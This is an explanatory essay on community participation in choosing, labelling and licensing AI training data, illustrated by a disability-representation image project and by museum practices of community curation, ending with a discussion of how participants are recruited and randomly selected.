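# Community Participation in Selecting and Curating AI Training Data, with Lessons from Museums

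## Training data decisions and degrees of participation

Developers train an AI model on a dataset of examples, such as photographs, texts or recordings, and adjust the model until its outputs fit the examples. The people who choose and describe these examples usually work for the developer. Community participation in training data means that the people whom a dataset describes make some of those choices themselves. Museums, archives and libraries faced a similar complaint, that experts had gathered and described collections on other people's behalf, and AI researchers have borrowed some of their answers.

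"Participation" can mean anything from filling in a form to running the project. Kinds of participation differ in which decisions people get to make, and the easiest way to see those decisions is to follow a single picture.

### From a photograph to a trained model

*Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes how a project lead at a Kenyan organisation for learners with vision impairments chose about ten pictures for his first pinboard. One shows two smiling girls with vision impairments in school uniform, each using a digital Braille device, with shelves of bulky Braille books behind them. To him, it showed girls getting an inclusive education and moving from paper to digital Braille, and it countered the stereotype that such children don't benefit from school. Suppose the organisation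 then included this picture in its final collection.

The first decision is the purpose of the data, and the community organisations had little say in it. Researchers at Microsoft wanted image generators to depict disabled people better. They chose people with vision impairments and people with dwarfism because the company's tests had produced especially poor images of both groups, and they found three organisations through an international NGO. Each organisation signed a contract that paid it and required 400 annotated photographs, to be released openly. But each community decided what counted as a good picture of it.

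The leads' sources were membership databases, social media, friends and, in two instances, the web. The Kenyan lead had trouble finding even one picture online that avoided the stereotypes, typically a white man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog. A dataset scraped from the web would have started with those stereotypical pictures.

The next decision is which pictures to keep. The researchers call the set of 400 photographs a Community Library, which shows how a community organisation wants to be represented. The leads named its themes, such as education or sport. The researchers required the themes to be roughly equal in size because too many pictures on one theme could bias a model towards it. With five themes of four sub-themes each, there are about 20 pictures per sub-theme. In very large web collections, software does this filtering and often removes pictures of marginalised groups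 as "low quality".

Annotation, or attaching labels or descriptions to each item, normally follows a label scheme, which lists and defines the permitted categories. The leads had no such scheme. They wrote down why they had chosen each picture and drew labelled boxes around up to five important objects, people or animals in it. OpenAI's GPT-4o then turned the picture and the written reason into a prompt, a short description from which an image generator can make a new picture.

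*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes the remaining steps. The researchers drew 100 prompts from each library, covering only about one photograph in four, and had three image generators produce a picture for each prompt. They screened out offensive results, such as a blindfold on a blind person. The lead then rated the pictures from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Each of the roughly 300 resulting examples is a triple: a generated image *x*, its prompt *p* and the lead's rating *r*. Training adjusts a model, the Community Scorer, so that its own score for *x* and *p* comes as close as possible to *r*. The finished Scorer is used to rate pictures in place of the lead, not to generate them. Training does not require the photograph of the two girls itself, only the prompt describing it, the images generated from that prompt and the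 lead's ratings of them.

The two remaining decisions are licensing and maintenance. A licence states who may use the dataset and for what. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same three organisations adapted Creative Commons clauses to write their own licences. Maintenance means deciding who may add, correct or remove items later. It is easily overlooked, but hard to avoid because a picture about the switch to digital Braille, for example, will date, and people's judgements also change. When the lead for the vision-impairment organisation re-rated some images after six months, his new ratings agreed only moderately with his original ones (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

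### Four kinds of data

The same picture could do quite different jobs in a model's development, and the openings for a community differ with the job.

Pretraining data is the very large general collection, mostly from the web, that a large model first learns from. A community can hardly curate it by hand, and Thieme and colleagues cite the volume of data, the computing power and the secrecy around many advanced models as obstacles. Fine-tuning data is a smaller, chosen set that adjusts a model after pretraining, and a few hundred examples can matter. To make the Community Scorer, the researchers fine-tuned Phi-4-Multimodal, a general model from Microsoft, on 70 per cent of the rated images (about 210 where the set was complete) and used the rest to pick the best version.

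Preference data records which outputs people favour. The lead's ratings are both preference data, because of what they record, and fine-tuning data, because of how they are used. Evaluation data is for testing a model and should stay out of its training. To test the Scorer, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts per community, generated pictures from them and asked the same leads only to rate the pictures.

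### Who may decide what

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power to the People?* that there is no agreed account of what meaningful participation in AI involves, so the term can be co-opted or confused with other activities. A workable definition is that people participate in making a dataset to the degree that they can decide its purpose, contents, labels, terms of use or later changes.

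That definition descends from city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, wrote as a former adviser to the US government's Model Cities programme, and she equated citizen participation with citizen power. Her ladder has eight rungs:

| Rungs | What people can do |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Nothing; officials "educate" or "cure" them |
| Informing, consultation, placation | Hear, speak and advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
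| Partnership | Negotiate with those who hold power |
| Delegated power, citizen control | Hold most of the decision-making seats, or manage the programme outright |

The middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder, which include consultation, are easily mistaken for real participation. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked some 300 residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic, then cited the vote as proof that residents had participated in a plan they had not helped to draw up. Consultation can still change a plan. Planners in Denver saw that local storekeepers overcharged poor residents, and assumed the residents needed lessons in shopping. The residents explained that those storekeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed on new credit institutions instead. Arnstein nevertheless considered consultation a sham when it stood alone, because nothing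 obliged officials to listen as Denver's did.

The Kenyan project does not fit on a single rung of the ladder, because the lead's power varied by decision. He held something close to delegated power over the contents of the library, but he could only accept or decline the purpose, and the researchers controlled the test prompts. He could write conditions into the licence, but the contract already asked for open release. The makers of any image generator decide whether to use the Scorer. Calling a dataset "participatory" is therefore not very informative without naming the decision involved.

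Arnstein herself listed several limits of the ladder. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. The second limit matters a good deal when one project lead rates images for thousands of people.

### Why paid labelling is not shared decision-making

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sorts participation into three kinds by the relationship between the parties. Participation as work covers everyone whose labour or behaviour contributes to a model, often without consent or pay. The paper's example is ImageNet, a dataset of millions of web photographs on which much of image recognition was built. Hundreds of thousands of people took the pictures, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled them. Participation as consultation means short projects in which designers ask for views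 and then leave. Participation as justice means long partnerships with mutual benefit. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes these as partnerships in which communities help determine whether and how anyone builds the model. Sloane and colleagues use the term "participation-washing" for presenting either of the first two kinds as shared power.

A labeller on such a platform might receive the photograph of the two girls with a fixed list of categories. She can tick "student" or "classroom", but she cannot add a missing category, such as digital Braille, or object to the picture's inclusion. Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, found it typical of crowdsourcing that the researchers' agenda defines the options before anybody answers. If she disagrees with other labellers, her answer may also be discarded. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), reviewing work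 published between 2020 and 2025 at seven research venues, criticise the search for a single "ground truth" label because it treats human disagreement as technical noise.

Labellers shape the model, whatever their instructions. Thieme and colleagues cite a finding that annotators from outside a region tended to prefer exaggerated, stereotypical pictures of it, and preferences like these end up in the data. But this influence does not give labellers authority. They did not choose to have that effect, and nobody asked them whether the question was sensible.

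Payment does not determine how much say participants have. The three disability organisations were paid and still decided what went into their libraries, while an unpaid volunteer may decide nothing. Arnstein observed that a programme can employ poor people at any rung of the ladder, sometimes for their skills and sometimes to keep them quiet. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes annotation workshops run on feminist principles, whose organisers wanted to acknowledge labour materially without letting the relationship become a transaction. Labellers are owed fair pay as workers, but it does not give them a say in the label scheme.

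By these standards the Kenyan project went beyond consultation, because the lead's choices stood. It is more doubtful that it amounts to participation as justice, because the collaboration ran for about three months and Sloane and colleagues ask for long-term commitment. They also doubt that a company can offer that commitment, since firms expect a product to spread to new places at little extra cost, while partnerships need upkeep in each place.

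### What archives and museums contributed

AI researchers came to the comparison with heritage institutions largely through archives. Jo and Gebru observed that developers of language and image models tended to take whatever data they could find on the internet, while archivists had argued for generations about what to keep and who should decide. They grouped the lessons from archives under five headings.

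- **Inclusivity:** begin with a mission statement that says what the collection is for, and search for material to fit it, instead of starting from what is available.
- **Consent:** let communities contribute in their own words and mark what is sensitive, as Indigenous communities do on the Mukurtu archive platform.
- **Power:** share costs and holdings through consortia, so that small institutions can afford careful collecting.
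- **Transparency:** record what was added or rejected, and have several people review the choices.
- **Ethics and privacy:** employ full-time data collectors under a professional code, with membership to lose if they break it.

The Hoover Archives in California illustrate the fourth lesson. A mission statement sets the topics, and a collection policy specifies where to look. Staff then appraise each group of documents for rarity, authenticity and future value, and in a final check they can still discard individual items that are irrelevant or raise privacy concerns. Jo and Gebru knew of nothing like it in machine learning. They conceded that such care takes time and money, that training datasets are much larger and often commercial, and that selective collecting concentrates power in the people who select.

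Archivists have since replied that the list omits provenance, the principle on which their practice rests. In an archive, a record makes sense only in the context of its creation, so archivists keep each creator's records together and in their original order. AI developers use the word more narrowly, to mean tracing a file to its source and rights holder. For the picture of the two girls, a rights record might name the photographer, while archival provenance would include the girls, the school, the lead's reasons, the pictures beside it and the researchers who asked for 400 pictures. A standard form can record some of this, but somebody has to interpret it. The criticism seems right, and it applies most strongly to web scraping, which separates each picture from nearly everything around it.

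In *Social Inclusion in Curated Contexts*, Huang and Liem (2022) extended the comparison to museums and to the stages after collection. Museums and AI systems both collect material, interpret it and present a selection to an audience, and bias can enter at any of these stages. Huang and Liem drew three principles from museum practice.

The first replaces neutrality with cultural humility. Curators acknowledge that their backgrounds shape their choices, and they follow an explicit collection policy that the museum revises over time. No museum tries to gather an unbiased sample of the world. Dataset makers who claim to have an unbiased sample give up the chance to examine the choices behind it.

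The second, situational interpretation, means that one object may need different descriptions for different audiences. A museum can hang a curator's text and a community member's text beside the same painting. A machine learning dataset usually has one vocabulary of labels, and adding every association to it produces labels that nothing in the picture supports. The problem is worse in the Community Scorer, because the lead must express everything they have to say about an image as one number.

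The third principle is community participation, in which local people decide what heritage matters to them and the museum respects their decision even when a curator would have chosen differently. Huang and Liem contrast this with low-paid labelling, in which minority workers are asked for standard descriptions rather than their own views. They were writing mainly about search engines, recommender systems and digital libraries, where users still see the item itself. Image generators show users new pictures, so the argument needs new support before it can be applied to them.

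### Better data and the right to decide

People who favour participation tend to give one of two reasons. The first is that communities know things developers do not, which makes the data better. The Kenyan lead would rate a picture highly if a learner had her hands properly on the device in an inclusive Kenyan classroom, even if the device looked slightly wrong. A developer checking only for accurate equipment would have marked the same picture down. The second reason is that people have a right to decide how others depict them and use their images, whether or not the model improves.

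A developer might involve a community in data decisions because doing so improves the data or because the community has a right to decide. These reasons often support the same practices, but they justify giving the community different amounts of power. If the only aim is better data, the developer can stop consulting the community after learning what its members know. A community with a right to decide keeps that right even then, including the right to refuse.

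Openly releasing images of disabled people should help more developers depict them well, but it also makes the images easier to misuse. Choksi and colleagues note that strangers have already used such images to create AI-generated influencers with Down syndrome and sell sexual content. The organisations could write restrictions into their licences, but they worried about how anyone would monitor or enforce them.

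## How museums let communities choose objects and tell stories

Museum professionals have argued for about fifty years over who should choose and describe their collections, so they have much more experience of sharing these decisions than dataset makers do. Some museums now work with community curators, people from outside the professional staff who help decide what a museum collects, shows or says. The power these curators have varies widely, and museum professionals have written some of the harshest accounts of it.

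### What curators normally decide

Curators usually choose which objects enter a museum, guided by its mission statement and collection policy. Outsiders can offer objects, but these may be similar to what the museum already has. In *Collecting with(in) the city*, which the international museum committees CAMOC and COMCOL published after a 2024 conference, curators from the London Transport Museum report that many offers come from transport enthusiasts who know the existing collection. Once a museum accepts an object, curators research its origin, maker and previous owners and write its catalogue entry.

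Museums select again, much more narrowly, when they choose what to display. The Detroit Institute of Arts owns more than 7,000 works of Asian art. *Whose Museum Is It Anyway?* (Jean and Anila, 2019) explains that curators narrowed these to roughly 300 while planning new Asian galleries, which opened in 2018 with 140. Staff also settle on a "big idea" for each group of objects, a sentence stating the story they want to tell with that group, and a committee of senior managers vets it.

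New museology, a movement that began in the 1970s, asked museums to put the people around them ahead of their own research and collecting. Museums began to collect everyday objects that ordinary visitors could recognise from their own lives. But professionals could still make every choice. Boast (2009), in *Neocolonial Collaboration*, argued that control had largely passed to museum educators and marketing managers, who chose whose voices visitors would hear.

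The ecomuseum is a more radical idea than new museology, which mainly changed whom the displays were for. An ecomuseum covers a territory, such as a valley or a neighbourhood, instead of a building. The things that matter to residents stay where they are, and the residents hold and govern them.

The International Council of Museums (ICOM) did not include community participation in its official definition of a museum until 2022. In 2019 it had proposed to define museums as "democratising, inclusive and polyphonic spaces". Members objected, partly because ICOM had not consulted them enough, and the general assembly postponed the vote. After several rounds of consultation, ICOM adopted a plainer definition in August 2022, under which museums "operate and communicate ethically, professionally and with the participation of communities". ICOM did not specify which decisions communities should take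 part in, so a museum that only invites comments on a finished display can claim to comply.

### The Wing Luke Museum's committees

The Wing Luke Museum in Seattle, which covers the history and art of Asian and Pacific Islander Americans, has built its exhibitions with community committees since the 1990s. The community also helped fund its founding. Wing Luke was a Chinese-American city councilman who died in a plane crash, and some of the money people had raised to search for his plane went to starting the museum. Beth Takekawa, the museum's director at the time, said in Beete's *Grant Spotlight* that staff do not decide an exhibition's themes or story.

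An exhibition can start with a proposal from the community. The Wing Luke Museum's *Community Process* invites proposals throughout the year. Staff review them in the new year and try to plan the schedule four or five years ahead, so the museum still makes the first choice about which subjects get an exhibition. The museum prefers open-ended proposals because other people will reshape them.

Staff then get to know people connected to the subject, informally and often away from the museum. From these contacts they form a Community Advisory Committee, usually of 10 to 12 volunteers but sometimes as many as 20. The deputy director, Cassie Chinn, said in an interview for the Pew Center for Arts and Heritage's *Push Me, Pull You* that the committee meets monthly for about a year. Despite its name, the committee decides the exhibition's main messages, themes, storyline and design, along with the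 accompanying teaching and events. Members also bring in other people, who contribute photographs, documents, objects and recorded memories.

The meetings include shared meals, drawing and the telling of personal stories, and the committee works towards consensus instead of a majority vote. Chinn recommends setting expectations early, since no member will see their vision realised in full. Staff mainly organise and facilitate, but they also need the skill to turn someone's story into an exhibition that visitors can understand.

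Staff can easily regain control over the written text. A committee member or someone the committee recommends usually writes it, though sometimes a staff member has to. For *What Lies Beyond the Paraphrase?*, Michelbach asked three of the museum's exhibition staff how they work with these writers. They advise giving the writer an outline with the number of panels and the approximate length of each label, then editing through several rounds. Staff remove academic language, explain terms only insiders would know, and try to give the writer reasons for their changes. This may take staff longer than writing the text themselves. They also recommend paying the writer if possible.

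Michelbach had learned why such care matters as an intern at the museum, while editing a blog for an exhibition about race. A Black author objected to the many dashes Michelbach had added, because the author preferred commas and wanted the piece "to still sound like me". Ordinary copy-editing had replaced the author's voice with Michelbach's without changing the argument.

The committee decides the story and design and usually supplies the words, while staff set the schedule and choose the committee's members. Choosing the members gives staff considerable power, since like-minded people reach consensus easily. These accounts also come from people who worked for the museum, and a member who lost an argument might describe the consensus differently. Takekawa concedes that nobody agrees with everything on display.

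Average annual attendance rose from 12,000 to 45,000 after the museum moved to a larger building in 2008, but Chinn found that most visitors did not understand how the exhibitions came about. The museum now displays photographs of committee members beside the credits.

### Residents who choose what to collect

Several city museums have let residents help choose which objects to acquire. These choices have a more lasting effect than choices about what to display, because a museum may keep an object for centuries after an exhibition closes.

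Birmingham Museums Trust spent the first year of Collecting Birmingham (2015–2018) mostly on focus groups about people's experiences of living in the city. It also recruited Collection Ambassadors to promote the project in different areas. After that year, the Trust concluded that most of the people who had responded to its open invitation already had some involvement in heritage. In the second year, the team went to neighbourhood venues and events instead, and more contentious objects emerged, some related to race and others to religion.

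Huang and Liem attribute the new suggestions to the greater diversity of respondents. The setting may also have contributed, since people might raise different subjects at a local event than in a focus group. Either way, the Trust would have missed these objects if it had assumed its first volunteers represented the whole city.

In Rotterdam, residents gained control of the selection rules as well. Echt Rotterdams Erfgoed ("Authentic Rotterdam Heritage") began with the Volkswagen minivan in which Kamen, a Bulgarian man, drove fellow Bulgarians to and from the Netherlands. Museum Rotterdam's staff saw the van as a symbol of a changing city and a changing Europe. The museum registered it as object number 0001 but let Kamen keep driving it because he still needed it.

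The museum identified 30 items itself and then asked residents for more. It was overwhelmed by the response, so it called for residents to form a collection committee. The committee has set the criteria and held regular meetings since 2017. By 2022 the collection had a hundred entries, including the mayor at the time, a church that feeds and shelters people in need, and the city's Summer Carnival.

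The Rotterdam committee writes the selection criteria itself, while most community curators choose items under a policy that professionals wrote. Leaving things with their owners also lets the collection include what no museum could store, such as a carnival or a mayor. But the museum can't guarantee to preserve anything in the collection, so if Kamen scraps the van, only the record of it will remain.

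Curators at the London Transport Museum first based their collecting projects on the transport authority's business plan, the mayor's transport strategy and the museum's forward plan. They dropped this scheme almost immediately and started talking to people instead.

One project grew out of an exhibition made by a staff network at the transport authority. In 2020 the network used the authority's internal website to mark Windrush Day, which honours post-war migrants from the Caribbean. With the writers' permission, the museum preserved their poems and prose, and it later turned the poems into animated films. The writers reviewed the animations throughout and made the changes they wanted. In 2021 the museum showed the films along its main visitor route. It couldn't carry over everything because of problems with music rights and with tracing interviewees' families for permission.

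The Black Beyond Data project considers an even earlier decision, about who asks the questions. In the Museums Association's *All things to all people* (2026), Sandra Shakespeare observes that museums often ask communities to respond to collections. The project asks what ethical practice would look like if descendant communities asked the questions. The article's illustration is a flag made by Fante people in Ghana and now held by Royal Museums Greenwich. A curator might ask a community member what the flag's symbols mean, while a descendant might first want to know how it came to be in Greenwich.

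### When the museum already owns the objects

Co-curation, in which staff and community members develop a display together, has become common. *People, not politics* (Sharp, 2026) reports on institutions across the UK that are co-curating displays about migration. However, most museums start with an inherited collection, which limits what new participants can decide.

The Detroit project shows the limits unusually clearly because Jean and Anila, who both worked on it, counted what became of the community's ideas. For the new Asian galleries, the museum hired 11 community consultants from 33 applicants, at $60 an hour. Over 18 sessions and nearly 50 hours, they and the staff came up with about 24 big ideas. Curators had already picked the 300 objects under discussion. The consultants spent 40 per cent of their time learning from curators and academics and only 30 per cent, about 15 hours,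 developing ideas with staff.

The group then presented its ideas to the committee of museum leaders, and the consultants' formal involvement tapered off. Curators and interpreters reworked the ideas to fit the space, the number of works available for rotation and the requests of donors. The museum had also decided to organise most galleries by culture to help with fundraising, and four cross-cultural ideas became ideas about a single culture. One original idea was that text in Asian paintings helps build a sense of community. The museum had too few suitable Indian paintings to keep changing the display, so the final version covers only Chinese paintings.

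Jean and Anila report that aspects of 83 per cent of the original ideas appear in the galleries. The word "aspects" makes this figure hard to interpret, since an idea could count if it survived in a label, a wall quotation or a digital activity. One consultant said at the opening reception that they could see how the museum had listened, but the staff made the final decisions without the consultants present.

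One consultant often objected that the museum owned no Philippine art, and he pressed it to acquire a piece before the opening. Staff took the point seriously, and the curator of Asian art realised that American art history courses largely ignored the Philippines. But acquisitions are slow and the deadline was close, so the museum did not solve the problem. Since the opening, visitors who identify as Filipino, Hmong or Vietnamese have left cards asking to see art from their cultures. The consultants had some influence over how the museum interpreted its collection but almost no influence over what was in it. Two of them also said they sometimes felt they had to perform their identity.

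The Tucson Museum of Art in Arizona tries to involve community curators for longer, from the conception of an exhibition until after its opening. Pegno, Brindza and colleagues (2024), in *Community-Based Curation*, describe how these curators help to set the preliminary themes, examine works of art, choose the essential ones and explain their choices. They also write exhibition texts and revise the museum's earlier labels. (Several museums now revise outdated terminology across whole catalogues.)

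Pegno and colleagues advise holding the first meeting away from the museum, preferably in a place that belongs to the community. They also accept that the museum has no right to know or share some information about an object. Their toolkit is a guide for other museums, so it is better evidence of what the Tucson museum intends than of how often a community curator has overruled the staff.

### "Empowerment-lite"

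In 2009 the Paul Hamlyn Foundation, a British charity, commissioned Bernadette Lynch, a former museum manager, to study community engagement at twelve UK museums and galleries. The foundation chose the twelve from about 40 that had a reputation for doing this well. At each one, Lynch brought together at least ten people, half staff and half community partners, who acted out scenes from their work together using methods developed by the Brazilian theatre director Augusto Boal. Lynch also used questionnaires, policy documents and private interviews.

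Lynch (2011) concluded in *Whose cake is it anyway?* that offers of participation typically amounted to "empowerment-lite", a term from the development theorist Andrea Cornwall. Lynch used it for projects in which people take part but the institution manages the result.

In one scene, based on a real experience, a museum employee shows a community partner her vision for a big new display, a drawing of a bus without wheels or windows. She asks the partner to consult the local group so that they can "co-produce" the display. The group makes some drawings. The employee grows anxious as she throws out those that don't fit her vision, then is relieved to find a couple she can use for the wheels and windows. Visitors would see the community's contributions and might call the display participatory, but the employee had decided its direction before consulting the group.

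The report's title comes from another workshop. A man who led a group for unemployed young people handed a gallery's senior manager a plate of cake. He gathered the staff around it and lined up the community members to wait for their slices.

Lynch found that museums tended to reward the partners who challenged them least, producing what she called a "false consensus". The finding is awkward for any museum that relies on agreement, including the Wing Luke, because an outsider can't tell from the exhibition whether people have worked through their differences or those who disagreed have stopped coming.

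Lynch put much of the blame on how museums funded community work. They paid for it with short-term grants, separate from their core budgets, so it stayed at the edge of the organisation. Staff felt they had to write positive reports to win the next grant, and some said that internal criticism counted as "negative". One senior manager illustrated the problem by pouring water from a jug into a glass for each of her staff, which left almost none for the public. To give the public more, she would have had to take some back from a curator, which she presented as a dilemma without a solution.

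Confidentiality probably made people franker, but it weakens the report as evidence. Lynch did not identify the museums behind the critical scenes and gave few numbers, so readers can't tell how common each problem was. But the foundation had picked museums with good reputations for this work, so there is little reason to think that others were doing better.

### Who controls the "contact zone"

The museums Lynch criticized could have fixed much of what she objected to by involving people earlier and funding the work properly. Robin Boast, then deputy director of Cambridge University's Museum of Archaeology and Anthropology, thought these changes would leave a more basic problem unsolved.

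Boast argued that museum professionals who adopted the term "contact zone" had kept the idea of cultures meeting but forgotten the unequal power between them. The literary scholar Mary Louise Pratt used the term in 1991 for places where cultures meet and clash, often with very unequal power, as under colonialism. The anthropologist James Clifford applied it to museums in 1997. Many museum professionals then took it up as a hopeful name for collaboration, and Manchester Museum used it to name a film studio where community members could talk about objects.

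Clifford's best-known example was a 1989 meeting at the Portland Museum of Art in Oregon. The museum had invited elders of the Tlingit, an Indigenous people of the north-west coast, to discuss objects in its collection so that staff could learn more about the objects. The elders instead used them to tell stories of continuing struggle and to remind the museum of what it owed their clans.

Boast's main example is a garden at Stanford University. In 1994 about a dozen sculptors from Papua New Guinea spent a summer there carving tree trunks and stones outdoors, and local people joined in. The sculptures now stand permanently on the campus, with lighting and explanatory panels. When Boast visited in 2008, Clifford said he thought the artists had expected something more long-term. As Boast understood it, the artists' gifts of time and work created lasting obligations, while their hosts saw permanent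 display as the reward. Boast did not accuse the hosts of bad faith, but the university's understanding of the exchange prevailed because it had the land and the sculptures.

Boast argued from these cases that the institution controls the objects, the money and the display, and that community members must also explain themselves in forms it can use, such as a catalogue entry or a recorded interview. When the two sides disagree about what the collaboration is for, he argued, the institution gets its way, however kind its staff are. Boast repeatedly expressed support for collaboration, but in the abstract of his published article he criticised museum practice that "seems to be persistently neocolonial" despite it. His argument leads towards Indigenous authority over collections and the return of objects, both of which go well beyond co-curating a display.

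Tony Bennett had made an earlier version of this criticism, regarding bottom-up exhibitions as little more than a subterfuge. Andrea Witcomb had already replied that museums are too varied and complicated to be simple instruments of an elite, and Rhiannon Mason had argued that visitors interpret displays for themselves. Both points seem true, but they concern how displays affect the public, not Boast's question of who controls the objects.

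*Reassembling the Collection*, a later volume of essays, responds more directly. It aims to move beyond a neocolonial reading of the contact zone by paying more attention to what Indigenous people themselves did in their dealings with museums. The Portland meeting partly supports this approach, because the elders used it for their own purposes. It also supports Boast, because the elders spoke forcefully but did not gain control of the collection. Colwell (2020) describes collaboration's role as limited in the title *Collaboration Is Only a Tool to Decolonize the Museum*.

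Boast's argument is strongest where a museum holds objects that it took or bought from the people it now consults. It applies less well to the Rotterdam van, which its owner kept, or to the Wing Luke Museum, which its own community helped to found. Somebody still controls the register or the exhibition schedule in these cases. But a museum can give up some kinds of control and keep others, and Boast's account barely allows for such differences.

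### What changed after the criticism

The Paul Hamlyn Foundation responded to Lynch with a programme intended to change whole organisations instead of paying for more projects. The foundation's *Our Museum* describes the programme as a direct answer to the issues she had raised. According to the Museums Association's *Embedding participatory practice* (2019), the programme supported nine institutions between 2012 and 2016, and the foundation published a review two years after it ended. The review described real participation as opening a museum to "community voices and agendas" and advised museums to assess their own practice before attempting it.

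A blog post, *Our Museum* (2016), credited the programme with "real change", though it counted twelve organisations instead of nine. A less encouraging doctoral study at Cardiff University, Westwater (2021), found a persistent "us and them" division between museums and participants, and listed Our Museum among several recent attempts to give museums a more egalitarian identity. The foundation's review is useful because it looked at what lasted, but the foundation had designed and paid for the programme it was assessing.

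The National Museum of the American Indian in Washington developed its opening exhibitions with Native community curators, one of the most visible experiments in community curation. In *Artifacts of Collaboration at the National Museum of the American Indian*, Shannon studied how the community curators and the museum's own curators produced the exhibition texts, which signalled to visitors that Native people were speaking. Shannon reports in *Our Lives* that the museum never asked the community curators what they thought of the process or the finished exhibits.

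Museums can describe in detail how they share decisions, but few of these accounts include a systematic follow-up with the people who were supposed to benefit, or a comparison of the community's choices with what curators would have chosen alone. The argument that community curation produces better collections therefore rests largely on examples such as Birmingham's second year.

### Where communities really decided

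The more convincing cases share several conditions. The first is that people joined before the museum had settled the subject, or brought the subject themselves. Lynch singled out Hackney Museum in London, where local people bring ideas for the Platform exhibitions and staff help carry them out. The London transport workers had finished their own exhibition before the museum got involved. In the bus scene, by contrast, the community arrived when only the wheels and windows were missing.

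Participants could also change the outcome, though to different degrees. Staff at the Museum of East Anglian Life told Lynch that co-production meant letting people shape an activity "so that it becomes a different thing". The Wing Luke committee meets this definition because an exhibition has no storyline until the members agree on one. Detroit meets it only in part, since its consultants could generate ideas but staff and managers could alter them afterwards. Jean and Anila acknowledged that at the highest level of co-creation, participants could have changed any aspect of the project at any stage, and that the museum had not been ready for this.

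It helped when the community controlled some of the material. Wing Luke committee members bring in people with their own photographs and stories, and Kamen kept his van. Glasgow's Open Museum instead opens the city's collections to local people, who use them to make exhibitions about their own concerns in their neighbourhoods. If people can only choose from what a museum already owns, earlier curators have made many of the decisions for them, as the Filipino consultant found in Detroit.

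Running the process takes time and particular skills. Takekawa valued facilitation, organising and relationship-building in her staff, and thought people forgave a museum's mistakes if they believed it would still be there in years to come. At Hackney, meetings went badly when staff chaired them. The museum then employed a respected local artist and activist to chair them, a small change that took the most powerful role in the meetings away from staff.

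Finally, the museum's leaders have to treat community participation as part of its ordinary work, with funding that continues after a project ends. Lynch found this most often in small organisations with close ties to their area. She believed that larger museums could adopt their ways of working, but she did not test this, and larger museums have more people to satisfy. One community partner said they "serve many masters". In Detroit, the views of the consultants, who were paid $60 an hour, had to compete with the demands of senior managers and donors and the need to meet an opening date.

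## Who takes part, for whom they speak and what they are paid

The Wing Luke Museum's staff choose the committee that shapes an exhibition, and most dataset projects start with a similar choice. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 "participation brokers", the researchers, practitioners and activists who bring outside people into machine learning projects. The brokers decided who took part and what participants worked on, and relied heavily on organisations they already knew.

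The brokers found it much easier to involve a system's intended users than people it would affect indirectly. The users of a diagnostic tool, for example, are doctors, and one broker said that projects were "nowhere near having patients participate in algorithm development". Like patients, the people a dataset describes are often affected indirectly. Image generators, for instance, depict blind people whether or not any blind person uses them.

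### Four ways to find participants

Organisers can issue an open call, draw a random sample, invite people for what they know, or ask an organisation to name a representative. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how 37 participatory AI projects recruited participants. Of these, 22 recruited through organisations, 17 through media, adverts or online platforms, 10 through personal networks and 6 through events; some used more than one method. The review has no separate category for random selection, and several projects did not record how they had found some of their participants.

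An open call lets people decide whether they belong to the group it addresses. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) describes how StammerTalk, a project started by speech researchers who stutter, invited anyone of any age or gender who identified as a stutterer to contribute recordings. But an open call mostly reaches people who follow the channels where it is posted and have time to spare, as Birmingham's museums found when most of their first volunteers already had some involvement in heritage.

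A few volunteers can also end up representing a whole country. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes World Wide Dishes, a dataset of regional food that accepted entries from any adult. Its public leaderboard at one point listed 85 Algerian dishes from four contributors and 33 Philippine dishes from one.

Organisers who need particular knowledge can pick people who have it, which social scientists call purposive sampling. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) studies Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds datasets about online abuse. Tattle invited journalists, social workers, psychologists and others who had faced abuse or worked closely with its victims. Such a group can include rare kinds of experience that a random draw would probably miss. However, the organisers decide which experience is relevant and can only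 invite people they know about.

An organisation that names a representative can supply contacts and trust that researchers lack. The five researchers interviewed by Kim and colleagues had mixed results from cold calls, and one described a colleague who emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a collaboration. Members can also complain to their organisation if its representative gets something wrong, but people who never joined cannot. One of the researchers warned, however, that staying with familiar contacts meant "talking to the same people with the same interests".

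### What random selection can guarantee

Random selection is attractive because nobody picks the participants. If organisers draw *k* people from a population of *n*, everyone has a *k*/*n* chance of a place, and each group's expected share of the panel equals its share of the population. On a small panel, a group's actual share can still be well below that.

Suppose a project picks 12 people at random from a large community of people with vision impairments, 8 per cent of whom are also deaf. The chance that none of the 12 is deaf is 0.92 to the power 12, or about 37 per cent. There is a 38 per cent chance that exactly one is deaf, and that person might have to speak for all the other deaf people in the community. The panel would need 36 members to bring the chance of having no deaf member below 5 per cent.

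This example assumes that everyone accepts the invitation. Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly selected people to consider a public question. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) report in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that typically only 2 to 5 per cent of those invited are willing to serve, and that some groups are more willing than others. If deaf people in the example were half as likely to accept as everyone else, they would make up only about 4 per cent of the volunteers. A random draw of 12 volunteers would then include no deaf people about 60 per cent of the time.

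Assembly organisers usually correct for this with quotas, such as minimum numbers of women and of young people. A panel can meet both quotas and still include no young women. Flanigan and colleagues instead estimate how likely each volunteer was to come forward, and give the less likely ones a better chance of selection. Among volunteers, someone who had a 1 in 50 chance of coming forward would be two and a half times as likely to get a place as someone who had a 1 in 20 chance, so their overall chances of serving would be equal.

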